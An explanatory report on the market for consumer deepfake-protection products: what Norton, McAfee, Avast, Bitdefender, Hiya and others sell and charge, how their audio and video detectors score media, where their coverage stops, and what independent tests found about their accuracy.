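# The market for consumer deepfake protection: incentives and real effectiveness

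## What is sold as deepfake protection

Consumer deepfake protection is a loose group of products that security companies sell to individuals as a defense against media faked with AI. A deepfake is a video, image or audio recording that AI has made or altered so that a person appears to do or say something they did not. Typical examples, according to The Star's *A major software brand has introduced a deepfake detector*, are swapped faces and words the speaker never said. Voice cloning uses a sample of a person's voice to generate new speech that sounds like them. It is used in many fake videos and, on its own, in phone calls. The products range from a feature in an antivirus program to a subscription that includes identity theft coverage, and the most expensive plans cost more than $360 a year.

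### The harms

Most of the detectors on sale address fraud by fake endorsement, in which a video shows a celebrity or business leader recommending an investment and a viewer sends money. TechRadar's *Norton adds deepfake protection to mobile apps* describes a fake Elon Musk promoting a new cryptocurrency coin and promising "huge gains". Such videos seldom arrive as attachments or downloads. According to the antivirus brand Avast (2026), people mostly encounter them during ordinary viewing, and YouTube accounts for the largest share of those Avast blocks on PCs. In October 2026, security experts told CBS News (*AI deepfakes pose risks to consumers, voters and others, security experts warn*) that fraudsters also copy the faces and voices of political candidates.

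Phone calls with a cloned voice exploit a family tie or a job. *Google запускає функцію виявлення фальшивих дзвінків для захисту від ШІ шахрайства* (Сизов, 2026) describes a call that shows "Mom" on the screen. The voice sounds exactly like hers and asks for money for an invented emergency, but the scammer has faked both the number and the voice. It is uncertain how much money people lose this way. *AI Voices Now Talk Like People. How to Beat the Scam Calls* (Stone, 2026) repeats an FBI total of more than $893 million for 2025, but that total covers every complaint that mentioned AI.

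In the remaining case, the fake shows the customer. Someone takes photographs of the customer from social media and turns them into a sexual image or video, or makes a clip in which the customer appears to say something disgraceful. The damage is humiliation, a lost job or blackmail. A detector is of little use to this victim, who already knows the material is fake and needs someone to find the copies and get them taken down.

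### The products and their prices

A detector is software that estimates how likely a piece of media is to be AI-made or AI-altered. McAfee, an antivirus company, announced one of the first for ordinary consumers in 2024. It ran on selected Lenovo PCs and required its own subscription, which The Star reported cost $9.99 a year in the United States. McAfee no longer charges separately for deepfake detection and now includes it in its Scam Detector, which comes with every paid antivirus plan, according to TechRadar's *McAfee is now bundling its Scam Detector with all its antivirus plans*. PC makers help sell it. Dell, for example, promotes McAfee to its customers with detection of deepfake videos "included at no extra cost", though they still pay for the McAfee subscription.

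Norton and Avast, both Gen brands, also offer deepfake detectors. Norton's worked at first only on certain new Microsoft PCs and reached phones in July 2025 (Gen, *Norton Adds Audio and Visual Deepfake Protection on Mobile*, 2025). Avast added Deepfake Guard to its Premium Security suite in February 2026. Trend Micro sells a separate app, ScamCheck, which looks for swapped faces during video calls, filters text messages and checks screenshots that users send in. The company tells customers that antivirus software alone does not protect them from all forms of scams, which gives it a reason to sell the same household a second product. It also offers a free Deepfake Inspector for video calls (Trend Micro, *Free Tech Tools*).

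The suites cost far more from the second year on. Tom's Guide's *McAfee+ Premium review* recommends the product but complains of "a steep $100 price hike" at renewal. Which?, the British consumer organization, compared ten antivirus providers in *The traps antivirus companies use to get you to overpay* and found large increases at almost all of them. Norton had the largest, from £19.99 to £84.99. First-year prices also depend on which website the customer buys from. In May 2026, Norton offered its 360 Deluxe suite at $49.99 on its main US site, while the site of its shopping guarantee listed what looks like the same suite at $28.80. *Avast Antivirus Cost and Plan Pricing*, whose reviewers bought a subscription to test it, describes the number of plans as overwhelming.

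Because customers don't buy the detector separately from the bundle, nobody can see how much they value it. It can give customers who joined at the low first-year price a reason to renew at the higher second-year price. That is an inference from the prices, though a fairly safe one.

Bitdefender, another antivirus company, instead sells deepfake detection as a separate app, RealCheck, which none of its other plans include. It launched the app in June 2026 in Australia and 13 other countries, according to *Bitdefender launches RealCheck app to spot deepfakes* (Mitchell, 2026). The customer pastes in a link or uploads a video and receives a report on how likely it is that the content was manipulated and, separately, whether it looks designed to deceive. Bitdefender charges $4.99 a month for 200 checks and $12.99 for 600. The seven-day trial allows 50 checks and turns into a paid subscription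 unless the customer cancels. A year of the cheaper plan costs about ten dollars more than the first year of Norton's whole suite.

AI or Not, a detection company that serves individuals, developers and businesses, starts free and then charges by use. In August 2025 its page *Get AI Detection API Key for Free* listed prices of one cent per second of video and four cents per image, so checking a three-minute clip cost $1.80. By November 2026 its *AI Detection Pricing* page also listed a $100-a-month business plan that includes the right to resell checks, which lets a firm sell deepfake detection without building a detector.

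Google's version of call screening, announced for Android phones in June 2026, checks whether a call comes from the contact's own phone. When a contact calls and both people use Google's phone app, the caller's phone sends a silent confirmation signal. If the signal is missing, the receiving phone checks with the contact's real device whether it is making a call. If it is not, a warning on the screen advises the user to hang up. According to Сизов, the check does not analyze the voice, so even a perfect clone does not help the scammer. The check does not cover a caller who rings from an unknown number and claims to be Mom on a borrowed phone. Google bears the cost, and the feature is on by default. Security companies also sell call screening inside their scam apps. Avast extended its Scam Guardian Pro to phones worldwide in February 2026, and Trend Micro promises warnings of scam calls in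 ScamCheck.

Paid identity monitoring services watch credit files and leaked data and alert the customer to signs of misuse, but they do not examine media. Norton's service, LifeLock, also provides specialists who help victims repair the damage. Norton has listed three LifeLock tiers at $189.99, $259.99 and $364.99 a year. McAfee combines scam alerts for video with identity monitoring and up to $2 million of identity theft coverage. Likeness services, which look for fakes of the customer and ask websites to remove them, come closest to what the victim of a sexual deepfake needs.

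Somebody other than the user also often pays for identity monitoring. Employers offer it as a staff benefit, and companies that lose customers' data in a breach commonly buy a year or more of it for the people affected. Those buyers may care more about being seen to respond than about how well the service works. Subscribers may not notice which product they are paying for. In Britain, for example, the Norton 360 Advanced plan combines deepfake protection, credit alerts, parental controls and a stolen-wallet service.

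| Product | First year | Each later year | Price from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norton 360 Deluxe (US) | $49.99 | $124.99 | Norton |
| Norton 360 with LifeLock Select (US) | $99.99 | $189.99 | Norton |
| Norton 360 Advanced (UK) | £34.99 | £149.99 | Norton |
| McAfee+ Premium | $49 | $149 | Tom's Guide |
| Avast Premium Security | $49.99 | $77.99 | *Avast Antivirus Cost and Plan Pricing*; Toolradar |
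| Bitdefender RealCheck, 200 checks a month | $59.88 | $59.88 | Bitdefender, twelve monthly payments |

### From a fake to an avoided loss

A detector saves someone money only if four things happen in order. The fake must fall within the product's coverage, meaning the platforms, languages, devices and media types it works on. The detector must flag the fake, the user must heed the warning, and heeding it must prevent a loss that would otherwise have occurred.

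These products cover less than the word "protection" suggests. Avast's Deepfake Guard analyzes English-language video on eight platforms and needs Windows 11. It scans automatically on the newest AI PCs. Owners of other powerful machines have to turn automatic scanning on, and owners of weaker ones have to install the feature and start each check manually. RealCheck accepts links from five platforms. Bitdefender checks only videos that contain speech, and it limits linked videos to five minutes and uploaded files to 100 megabytes. It therefore cannot check a silent sexual deepfake, and tools that accept only links or files cannot check a live phone call.

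Tests can show whether a detector flags the fakes it covers, but how users will behave is harder to establish. An app that checks links users submit helps only people who already have some doubt, and Bitdefender itself warns that by the time doubt sets in, "you may have already clicked, shared, or responded". Mitchell questions whether people will take the extra step of checking when scams rely on speed, emotion and habitual scrolling. Bitdefender's answer is a shareable report, which lets one careful relative check a video and forward the result to the family chat.

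Sellers seldom discuss the last link, which is whether the loss would have happened without the product. Someone suspicious enough to check a video might never have sent the money, or a bank might have stopped the payment. So a count of detections, such as the 159,378 deepfake scams that Gen reports for the last quarter of 2025 in Avast's announcement, does not measure losses avoided. The product prevents a loss only if all four links hold, so their probabilities multiply. If each held half the time (an invented figure), the product would prevent a loss from one fake in sixteen.

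### Measuring a detector

Suppose a detector examines 100 videos, of which 10 are fake and 90 are real. It scores each video from 0 to 100 and flags as fake any that score above 50, a threshold set by its maker. It flags 8 of the 10 fakes and misses the other two, so its sensitivity, the share of fakes that it flags, is 80 percent. It also flags 9 of the 90 real videos, which are false alarms, so its specificity, the share of real videos that it doesn't flag, is 90 percent.

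The maker can trade one kind of error for the other by moving the threshold. At 30, the same detector might catch all 10 fakes but raise 27 false alarms, while at 80 it might raise only 2 false alarms but catch only 5 fakes. Researchers therefore often report the AUC ("area under the curve"), which doesn't depend on a particular threshold. It is the share of all possible pairs of one fake and one real video in which the fake gets the higher score. Here, 10 fakes and 90 real videos make 900 pairs, so if the fake scores higher in 846 of them, the AUC is 0.94. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A detector with a high AUC can still be sold with a poorly chosen threshold.

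Sellers like to advertise accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right. Here the detector correctly labels 8 fakes and 81 real videos out of 100 videos, so its accuracy is 89 percent. A program that called every video real would be 90 percent accurate, because 90 of the 100 are real.

The share of warnings that are correct depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of fakes among all the media a user meets. In the example, the base rate is 10 percent, and 8 of the detector's 17 warnings are correct. If only one video in 100 were fake, the same detector would raise about ten false alarms per hundred videos, and roughly one warning in thirteen would be correct. The base rate is likely to be this low for a detector that scans everything a person watches. It is higher for a stand-alone checker, because people use it on videos they already suspect. If half of those are fake, nearly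 nine warnings in ten will be correct.

Customers cannot work out any of these numbers at home. When the detector gives no warning, they cannot tell whether the video is real or the detector missed a fake. When it warns them and they close the video, they usually never learn whether the warning was correct. Economists use the term "credence good" for a product whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. RealCheck ends its reports by inviting users to rate the verdict as "Spot on", "Partially correct" or "Way off", but only users with another way to check the video could judge this.

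## How a consumer detector reaches its verdict

A Norton customer watching YouTube on a Windows laptop comes across a video in which a famous investor's cloned voice recommends a cryptocurrency. Norton's software analyzes the audio as it plays, scoring how likely the voice is to be synthetic and checking whether the content resembles a scam. If the results are suspicious enough, it displays a notice. Other consumer detectors work similarly, but they differ in how they receive the clip and whose computer analyzes it.

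### From sound to score

Most of these products concentrate on sound because that is mostly what scammers fake. Tarre (2026) reports in *Gen & Intel unveil on-device deepfake scam defence* that many of the scams Gen intercepted paired a cloned voice with footage that differed only slightly from a genuine recording.

Digital sound is a list of thousands of measurements per second. Detectors usually convert these measurements into features, numbers that describe the sound in a more useful form. A common choice is the spectrogram, a picture with time on one axis, frequency on the other, and brightness showing how strong each frequency is at each moment. Speech generators can leave slight irregularities in this picture that a listener would not notice. McAfee looks for AI-made speech with a convolutional neural network, a type of model that runs small pattern-matching filters across its input.

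McAfee's description stops there, but *Detecting Audio Deepfakes on the Edge* (Pascu, Oneata and colleagues, 2026) explains every step of a detector built for a similar setting, a browser on an ordinary computer. The researchers started with Wav2Vec2, a large speech model trained to fill in hidden parts of recordings in many languages. It has 24 main layers, each of which processes the output of the one before. They kept only the early layers, which preserve more of the fine distortions that speech generators leave behind. The resulting detector was faster than the full model and more accurate on unfamiliar recordings.

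The early layers supply 768 features. A small classifier, trained on recordings already known to be real or fake, multiplies each feature by a learned weight and adds up the results, plus a constant. It then converts the total, *z*, into a score between 0 and 1:

*score* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a total of 2 gives 0.88. Users can safely read 0.88 as an 88 percent chance that the clip is fake only if the maker has calibrated the scores, meaning that it has checked them against clips of known origin and found that about 88 in 100 clips with that score are fake. The same caution applies to the "manipulation percentage" in a RealCheck report.

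The detector then compares the score with its threshold. McAfee lets users of its Scam Detector choose High, Balanced or Low sensitivity, but the setting applies to the whole product, which also checks texts and emails. Lagonsin (2026), who received Avast's Deepfake Guard as a gift from the company, writes in *Hands-on review* that it leaves little room for such adjustments.

### The check for scam intent

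Gen looks for synthetic media that comes with signs of a scam, such as promises of guaranteed returns, pressure to act quickly, or instructions to continue the conversation on another platform. A synthetic voice alone is not a sign of fraud. There is far more harmless AI-made video online than scam video, as Gen points out in *From helpful AI to harmful deepfakes* (2026), and ordinary creators now routinely use synthetic narration and voice cloning. A detector that warned about every synthetic voice would constantly interrupt its users.

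Requiring both signs cuts false alarms sharply but misses more real scams. In an invented example, a voice check flags 80 percent of scam deepfakes and 10 percent of harmless videos. A second check then confirms 90 percent of the flagged scams and 2 percent of the flagged harmless videos. Together, the checks catch 72 percent of the scams and raise an alarm on 0.2 percent of the harmless videos.

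The second check also narrows what counts as a threat. A fake in which a politician confesses to a crime or a teacher insults a pupil may pass without a warning because it doesn't ask for money. It is hard to tell how strictly Gen applies this rule, because Norton describes one of its settings as a notice for AI-generated voices in general. McAfee promises an alert when a video contains AI-generated audio and shows which parts are synthetic. Bitdefender rates manipulation and deception separately, so a harmless parody can score high on the first and low on the second.

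When Avast's detector flagged a video in Lagonsin's test, the video kept playing while a desktop notification appeared, advising caution because the audio might be artificial.

### On the device or in the cloud

Norton, Avast and McAfee analyze sound on the customer's PC. New "AI PCs" have a neural processing unit (NPU), a part of the processor designed to run neural networks quickly on little power. *Deepfake detected* (Sharma, 2025) presents Norton's argument that using the NPU requires no upload, causes no delay and keeps data on the device. The privacy argument is strong for automatic scanning, because a cloud service would need a continuous copy of whatever the customer watches. Local processing also saves the seller the cost of servers.

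Detection on a phone or in live use requires a smaller model. Larger speech models generally detect fakes more accurately, but Pascu and colleagues note that one with two billion parameters is too heavy for either setting. Video detectors have the same limit. *Stop My Dancing! Understanding, Detecting and Attributing Motion-Aware Deepfake Videos* (2026), which studies fakes that animate a person's whole body, describes a full detector that needs 1.6 gigabytes of memory and a reduced version for phones that needs 164 megabytes. The reduced version runs almost four times as fast, but its AUC is only 0.756. *Stop My Dancing!* therefore recommends the reduced version as a first filter and the full model for decisions that require high confidence.

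A cloud service can run a larger model than a phone can, update it for everyone at once and work as well with old phones as with new ones. But the customer has to trust the company with the uploaded material, which may be acceptable for a public advertisement but less so for an intimate video or a relative's voice message. Bitdefender promises not to keep uploaded videos on its servers, although it saves the history of checks to the customer's account.

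Gen has run detection both on the user's device and in the cloud. It put voice analysis on PCs first. In the second half of 2025, it released a preliminary cloud check for manipulated pictures, which also gave it data for improving the detector. In January 2026, it previewed a version of the picture check that runs on Intel's newest chips. The preview covered well-known public figures, for whom Gen has verified reference material. Gen hopes to cover impersonated family members later.

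Norton's detector benefits from an NPU but also runs on ordinary PCs with at least six processor cores. The reviewer in Tom's Guide's *I tested Norton's Deepfake Protection* noticed little slowdown on an older ThinkPad but concluded that a laptop with an NPU was worth the extra money. Intel and Qualcomm, Gen's partners on the feature, have a commercial interest in that conclusion.

### What Norton's PC feature covers

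Norton's support page, last modified on July 21, 2026, lists six languages for the PC feature: English, Spanish, French, German, Czech and Japanese. Automatic scanning works on YouTube in any browser, but on Facebook, X, TikTok, Vimeo, Instagram, Dailymotion and Twitch only in Chrome, Edge or Firefox. The player's sound must be on, so the feature does not check muted videos.

The feature needs Windows 11. On PCs with Qualcomm chips, which were the first to get it, automatic detection covers only YouTube. A battery-saving option stops automatic scanning when power runs low.

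Whether Norton's Deepfake Protection scans automatically by default depends on the computer. Norton says it automatically installs and enables the feature on AI PCs and on powerful ordinary PCs, but adds on the same page that automatic scanning is off by default on PCs without an AI chip. A customer who buys the suite for its deepfake protection and never opens the settings may therefore have a detector that has never scanned a video.

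In November 2026, Norton's sales and support pages listed different limits for automatic detection. The sales page's footnotes restricted it to English and required 16 gigabytes of memory on an ordinary PC, while the support page listed six languages and 8 gigabytes. Norton may not have updated one of the pages, but a German-speaking buyer cannot tell from them whether the feature will work.

In the mobile version, the user copies a link into Norton's Genie assistant, which analyzes the video and returns a summary. It checks the voice and looks for faint deformations in people's faces and bodies, according to TechRadar's report at launch. Norton says it accepts only public YouTube videos in English and requires an internet connection. In November 2026 the company still described the mobile version as early access.

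McAfee's detector works automatically, like Norton's PC feature, but McAfee names only YouTube, TikTok and Facebook as examples of the sites it covers. Shivam reported in *McAfee launches Deepfake Detector in India* that the detector handled only English at its Indian launch and required a Microsoft Copilot+ PC. Bitdefender's RealCheck runs on ordinary phones. Bitdefender advertises analysis of "the audio and visuals", but its explanation of how the app detects deepfakes covers only the audio track and calls audio the most reliable signal. If that explanation is complete, the app would have little to detect in a video that combines a swapped face with a genuine voice.

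### Calls, WhatsApp videos and meetings

Many of the fakes that worry families do not come from a public video site. The table shows whether each product would be running in three such cases.

| Product | Cloned-voice phone call | Video received on WhatsApp | Live meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norton on a PC | No | Only if it plays on the PC and the user starts a manual scan | Only on the PC, with a manual scan |
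| Norton's mobile link checker | No | No | No |
| McAfee's detector | No | Not among the sites it names | Not among the sites it names |
| Bitdefender RealCheck | No | Yes, if the user uploads the file and it contains speech | No |
| Hiya's Call Screener | Only for unknown callers, with call forwarding on | No | No |

Norton's manual scan analyzes whatever sound is playing in any app, including a video call. The Tom's Guide reviewer, who had wanted to check videos from WhatsApp, was disappointed that it cannot open saved files. In a meeting, the user would have to suspect a colleague's voice early enough to press Start. Software that works inside the meeting service avoids some of this difficulty. The University of Maryland's *OmniSpeech Launches Real-Time Voice Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes one example, AI Detect, a voice detector available in Zoom's app marketplace.

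Norton also sells a call filter, Safe Call, but it blocks or labels calls before the user answers, when there is no voice to analyze. Call Screener, from the caller-identification company Hiya, answers unknown calls for the user and asks why the person is calling, while Hiya's servers look for signs of an AI-generated voice or a risky request. The service is available in the United States and Canada, in English, French and Spanish. It requires call forwarding, which not every carrier supports.

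Hiya screens calls from unknown numbers but never from the user's contacts. That is sensible for everyday use, but a scammer who fakes a mother's number as well as her voice will probably get through unscreened. Hiya says its separate AI Phone app, which costs $9.99 a month, detects AI voices in calls and voicemail. The app's call features also depend on forwarding.

In South Korea, the mobile operator LG Uplus has a calling app, ixi-O, that checks live calls on the phone without sending the audio elsewhere. The app detects speech, converts it to text and passes the text to a small language model trained on records of real phone scams from the police and the National Forensic Service. Another model checks for a synthetic voice. If the call appears dangerous, the phone sounds an alert and shows a pop-up. *Real-time On-device Vishing Detection and Anti-DeepVoice Protection* (2025), a case study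 from the mobile operators' trade association GSMA, gives the company's own figures of 95 percent accuracy and about 5,500 detections a month. The app shows that a phone can run both checks during a conversation, though LG Uplus had the advantage of controlling the calling app.

### Why detectors fail

A detector can miss a fake even within its coverage. Its classifier learns whatever separates the real recordings from the fake ones in its training data, which may be the marks left by a few generators. When a new generator leaves different marks, accuracy drops. Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues (2026), in *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media*, call this the field's central open challenge.

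Older speech generators finish with a vocoder, which turns a description of speech into audible sound. Many newer ones use a neural codec, a pair of networks that compress speech into short codes and rebuild it from them. *What Survives the Codec Shift* (Xu, 2026) explains that this change makes it harder for detectors to recognize fakes from systems they were not trained on.

Because many of the new generators are proprietary, researchers often train detectors on a substitute, real speech that they pass through a neural codec and label fake. This helps, but Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) find in *Mitigating Proxy-to-Wild Domain Gap in Deepfake Speech* that the benefit often fails to carry over to real generators, and they assembled a harder test with 40 unfamiliar ones. The substitute also teaches the detector to treat traces of the codec as evidence of fakery, even though a genuine recording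 that has passed through the same codec carries them too. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) found that detectors trained this way were the most fragile when the audio was compressed.

Phone networks, streaming sites and messaging apps compress audio by discarding detail that listeners will hardly miss, but that detail often includes the subtle cues that give a fake away. Detectors trained on clean recordings therefore lose accuracy on the audio consumers receive. *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression* (2026) describes this as a recurring problem throughout the field. Formats such as MP3 do moderate damage, and neural codecs do more. Developers can reduce the loss by compressing both real and fake recordings during training, so that detectors don't treat compression as a sign that a recording is real or fake.

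Most voice detectors expect three or four seconds of audio. If a clip is shorter, the software usually pads it, and the padded clip no longer resembles the training data, which lowers accuracy, according to *Audio Deepfake Detection at the First Greeting* (2026). McAfee asks for six seconds. A ten-minute investment video easily provides that much, but a phone caller can say "Mom, I've had an accident" in less time.

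The hardest clips to classify mix real and synthetic material. Editors routinely combine genuine footage with AI retouching, replaced backgrounds and conventional corrections, so "real or fake?" may not have a single right answer. A scammer may need to replace only one sentence in a genuine interview. Suppose a detector splits a three-minute video into sixty three-second pieces, four of them fake. If it scores the fake pieces 0.95 and the others 0.05, the average is 0.11, which is too low to reveal the fake. The detector could instead flag the video whenever any one piece looks fake. But if it wrongly flags one real piece in a hundred, and the errors are independent, it has a 45 percent chance of flagging an entirely genuine three-minute video.

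## What independent tests of detectors found

Since 2024, researchers and journalists have measured how often these weaknesses lead to a wrong verdict. They mostly tested free research software and services sold to businesses, newsrooms and platforms, and mostly on still images, so their results apply only indirectly to a voice detector inside an antivirus suite. The tests do show how well commercial detectors work on fakes that the sellers did not choose, and how easily a poor detector can score well.

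### Deepfakes that circulated in 2024

Researchers used to test detectors mainly on laboratory fakes, often made with outdated software, and many detectors achieved an AUC close to 1. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) instead used media that people had come across in 2024 and suspected of being fake. Much of it came through TrueMedia.org, a nonprofit whose free website checked media for journalists and, from September 2024, for the general public. The collection contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. Seven people labeled the items by tracing them to their original sources, consulting fact-checkers and looking for signs of AI, and discarded any they could not label.

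Free detectors did little better than guessing. GenConViT, a video detector, had an AUC of 0.96 on its developers' own test material and 0.63 on the new collection. AASIST, an audio detector, dropped from 1.00 to 0.43. Commercial detectors did better. The 22 models tested came from seven organizations, including Hive, Reality Defender, AI or Not and Hiya. The highest accuracy was 78 percent on video, 89 percent on audio and 82 percent on images. Of the images that the best image model flagged as fake, 99 percent were fake, but it missed 29 percent of the fakes.

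Contracts with the companies prevented the team from revealing which company earned which score, so the results can't help anyone choose a product. The audio figure also probably overstates how well the detectors work. When the labelers could not trace a recording, they marked it fake only if they heard signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors had flagged it. A fake that fooled the commercial detectors could therefore be left out of the test, a limitation that Chandra and colleagues acknowledge. They also conclude that detectors fall short of human analysts, whose accuracy they put at 90 percent or more, but they based that figure on how often their own labelers agreed with each other and did not test people separately.

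The team ran the commercial models in December 2024, and the sellers have had two years to retrain them, so the exact percentages are out of date. The test material is still relevant. People submitted items to TrueMedia because they could not tell whether the items were real, so the collection is harder than an ordinary social media feed but similar to what customers are likely to paste into RealCheck. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), which presents a new detection system, still cites the finding that no commercial model reached 90 percent, along with later tests of commercial tools that found a similar gap.

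### Political fakes and the always-fake baseline

One of those later tests, *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025), comes from Purdue University, with funding from the US National Science Foundation. The team took 232 images and 173 videos from a database of mostly American political deepfakes that had spread on social media. Ten hired annotators judged each item by eye. Specialists in political deepfakes then checked the doubtful ones against fact-checks and their own knowledge of the events. In September 2025 the team ran nine commercial tools on the images and three on the videos.

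A database of suspected deepfakes naturally contains far more fakes than real items. The published results imply 200 fake and 32 real images, and 141 fake and 32 real videos. A program that labeled everything fake would therefore be right on 86.2 percent of the images and 81.5 percent of the videos. Lin and colleagues used this as their baseline. Four of the nine image tools beat it: Reality Defender with 93.5 percent, Incode with 91.1, Is It AI with 89.6 and AI or Not with 89.2. None of the video tools did. Incode scored 77.3 percent, AI or Not 75.1 and Hive 44.5.

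The paper's methods section gives counts that conflict with those elsewhere in the paper: 214 fake and 18 real images, and 146 fake and 27 real videos. Those counts would raise the baseline to 92.2 percent on images and 84.4 percent on videos, and only Reality Defender would exceed it. The lower baselines are almost certainly right, because one of the AI models tested apparently called everything fake and scored exactly 86.21 percent on images and 81.50 percent on videos.

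The other contradiction is over the meaning of "false acceptance rate" (FAR). In the tables, it is the share of fakes that a tool passes as real, but the text explains Hive's 66 percent rate on video as a tendency to call real videos fake. The rate works out to 93 misses among 141 fakes, and Hive wrongly flagged only three of the 32 real videos, so its actual problem was missing fakes.

AI or Not had the opposite problem on video. It caught 117 of the 141 fakes but also flagged 19 of the 32 real videos as fake, and its AUC was only 0.59. This result matters more to households than most of the others because AI or Not sells video checks to individuals.

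The always-fake baseline can show that a high accuracy figure is unimpressive, but it is a poor way to rank tools. Hive's image tool scored 83.6 percent, below the baseline, but it wrongly flagged only one of the 32 real images, while the baseline flags all of them. Its AUC was 0.94, which means it can tell fakes from real pictures quite well. Incode was one of four image tools that beat the baseline, but it probably does not belong there, since its AUC was 0.53, hardly better than guessing. Incode designed its tool for identity checks, and it rejects pictures without a large enough face, so its accuracy covers only the pictures it accepted.

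A test collection that is mostly fake also makes warnings look more reliable than they would be in daily use. Reality Defender's percentages work out to 188 of 199 fakes caught and four false alarms on 32 real images, so 98 percent of its warnings were correct. In an ordinary feed, where fakes are rare, most of its warnings would be wrong. The false-alarm rate matters most for automatic scanning, but the test had too few real images to measure it precisely. Four errors in 32 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 4 to 29 percent.

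Lin and colleagues also defined "fake" broadly. They counted memes, cartoons and ordinary Photoshop work, although a detector that looks for traces of AI may have good reason not to flag them. They removed real videos with fake audio because they wanted to study only visual deepfakes, but Gen reports that many investment scams combine genuine-looking footage with a cloned voice.

### One hundred hard images

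*VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) is a deliberately difficult test set of 79 fake and 21 real images, chosen to probe detectors' known weak spots. The fakes include selfies in which only the face has changed, stills from AI video generators, talking avatars with a faint glowing outline, and real photographs that a phone's AI tools have partly altered. Of the 100 images, 78 are small, measuring no more than 256 pixels on the longer side. The researchers, from universities in Portugal and India, tested 36 models: five commercial services, seven general-purpose AI models that accept images, and 24 open-source detectors.

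Calling everything fake would earn 79 percent accuracy here. To avoid rewarding that, Deshmukh and colleagues ranked the models by the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, which takes all four kinds of verdict into account:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP (true positives) is the number of fakes the detector flags, and TN (true negatives) is the number of real images it doesn't flag. FP (false positives) is the number of real images it flags, and FN (false negatives) is the number of fakes it misses. The numerator is TP times TN, minus FP times FN. The denominator scales the result to run from −1, when every verdict is wrong, to 1, when every verdict is right. If a detector calls everything fake, TN and FN are both zero, which makes the numerator and denominator zero, and statisticians by convention set the coefficient to 0.

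Hive caught 24 of the 79 fakes, missed 55 and raised no false alarms on the 21 real images. Its coefficient is (24 × 21 − 0 × 55) / √(24 × 79 × 21 × 76) ≈ 504 / 1,740 ≈ 0.29. Its accuracy was 45 percent, far below the dummy's 79, but it correctly ranks above the dummy by coefficient. GLM-5.2, a general-purpose model, was right on 71 percent of the images, but it flagged all 21 real ones as fake and its coefficient was −0.15.

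Neural Defend scored highest, at 0.88. It caught all but one of the fakes it judged but wrongly flagged three real images. Reality Defender was second, at 0.65. The other three commercial services flagged no real images but caught few fakes: TruthScan caught 35 percent, Hive 30 percent and Sightengine 25 percent.

The threshold explains much of this. TruthScan and Hive had AUCs of 0.92 and 0.90, so they usually gave a fake a higher score than a real image. But most of the fakes scored below 0.5, the threshold the test used for counting an image as fake. With a lower threshold, both would have caught many more fakes but raised some false alarms. Sightengine's AUC was 0.70, so a different threshold would probably have helped it less.

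The paper describes 0.5 as the services' default threshold, but Deshmukh and colleagues chose to apply that cut-off to all five. TruthScan, for instance, returns its own verdict along with a score, and the researchers used only the score. Neural Defend runs several checks on each image, and they used the highest result, which favors catching fakes. Some of the gap between the top- and bottom-ranked services may therefore come from how the researchers converted the outputs into verdicts, not from the detectors.

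Deshmukh and colleagues call their collection a stress test and warn against reading its percentages as accuracy in everyday use. They ran each model once and calculated no margins of error. A perfect record on 21 real images doesn't establish that a detector rarely raises false alarms, because one that wrongly flags 13 percent of real images would still have about one chance in twenty of getting all 21 right.

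### Tests by journalists and investigators

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, looked more closely at false alarms in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026). It collected 15 authentic images related to the US–Iran war from news organizations and Google Earth. It then had AI models produce two altered versions of each, one with better lighting and a blurred background, and one with a changed meaning, for example by showing a missile striking a ship or different flags. It submitted all 45 images to the free or cheapest version of each of five tools.

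ScamAI labeled six of the 15 authentic images AI-generated, ZeroGPT mislabeled three, and AI or Not mislabeled one. Hive and Sightengine got all 15 right but did worst on the images with a new meaning. Sightengine recognized five of those 15, compared with 12 for ScamAI, 14 for ZeroGPT and all 15 for AI or Not. The audit gives Hive's result as both "nine" and 73.33 percent, which would be 11 images, but Hive ranks fourth either way.

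Four tools appeared in at least two of these three image tests. The counts in the first two columns below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Tool | Political images, September 2025 | Hard images, July 2026 | War images with a new meaning, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality Defender | 188 of 199 fakes caught, 4 of 32 real images flagged | 66 of 79 caught, 2 of 21 flagged | Not tested |
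| AI or Not | 176 of 200 caught, 1 of 32 flagged | Not tested | 15 of 15 caught, 1 of 15 flagged |
| Hive | 163 of 200 caught, 1 of 32 flagged | 24 of 79 caught, 0 of 21 flagged | 9 or 11 of 15 caught, 0 of 15 flagged |
| Sightengine | Not tested | 20 of 79 caught, 0 of 21 flagged | 5 of 15 caught, 0 of 15 flagged |

Across all three tests, Hive wrongly flagged only one of 68 real images, but the share of fakes it caught ranged from 30 to 82 percent. The company may have changed its model between tests, though differences between the pictures probably explain more of that gap. A seller could truthfully advertise either figure. Reality Defender held up best across two very different collections.

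ScamAI labeled 93 percent of the lightly edited images AI-generated, AI or Not 87 percent and ZeroGPT 80 percent, while Hive and Sightengine labeled 27 percent. The high figures are literally correct, since AI had edited every image, but someone who wants to know whether a bombing happened will take "AI-generated" to mean that it did not. Around March, Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu posted a genuine video of himself in a café to counter rumors of his death. Hive rated it 96.9 percent likely to be AI-generated, apparently because a light edit or filter had blurred the background, and social media users circulated the score as proof that he was dead.

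Checking a result with a second tool doesn't help much, because the five tools gave conflicting results in 35 of the 45 cases.

The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?*, from February 2026, covers more kinds of media. Reporters ran over 1,000 scans with more than a dozen detectors and chatbots. Many tools identified a simple picture of two people laughing, which ChatGPT had just made, as fake, but ChatGPT did not. They had more trouble with a picture of an invented seaside port, perhaps because some were trained mainly on faces. Most missed AI alterations to real photographs, including an altered picture of an arrested woman that the White House had posted. The tools generally recognized real images better than fake ones, as did most commercial services in the test by Deshmukh and colleagues.

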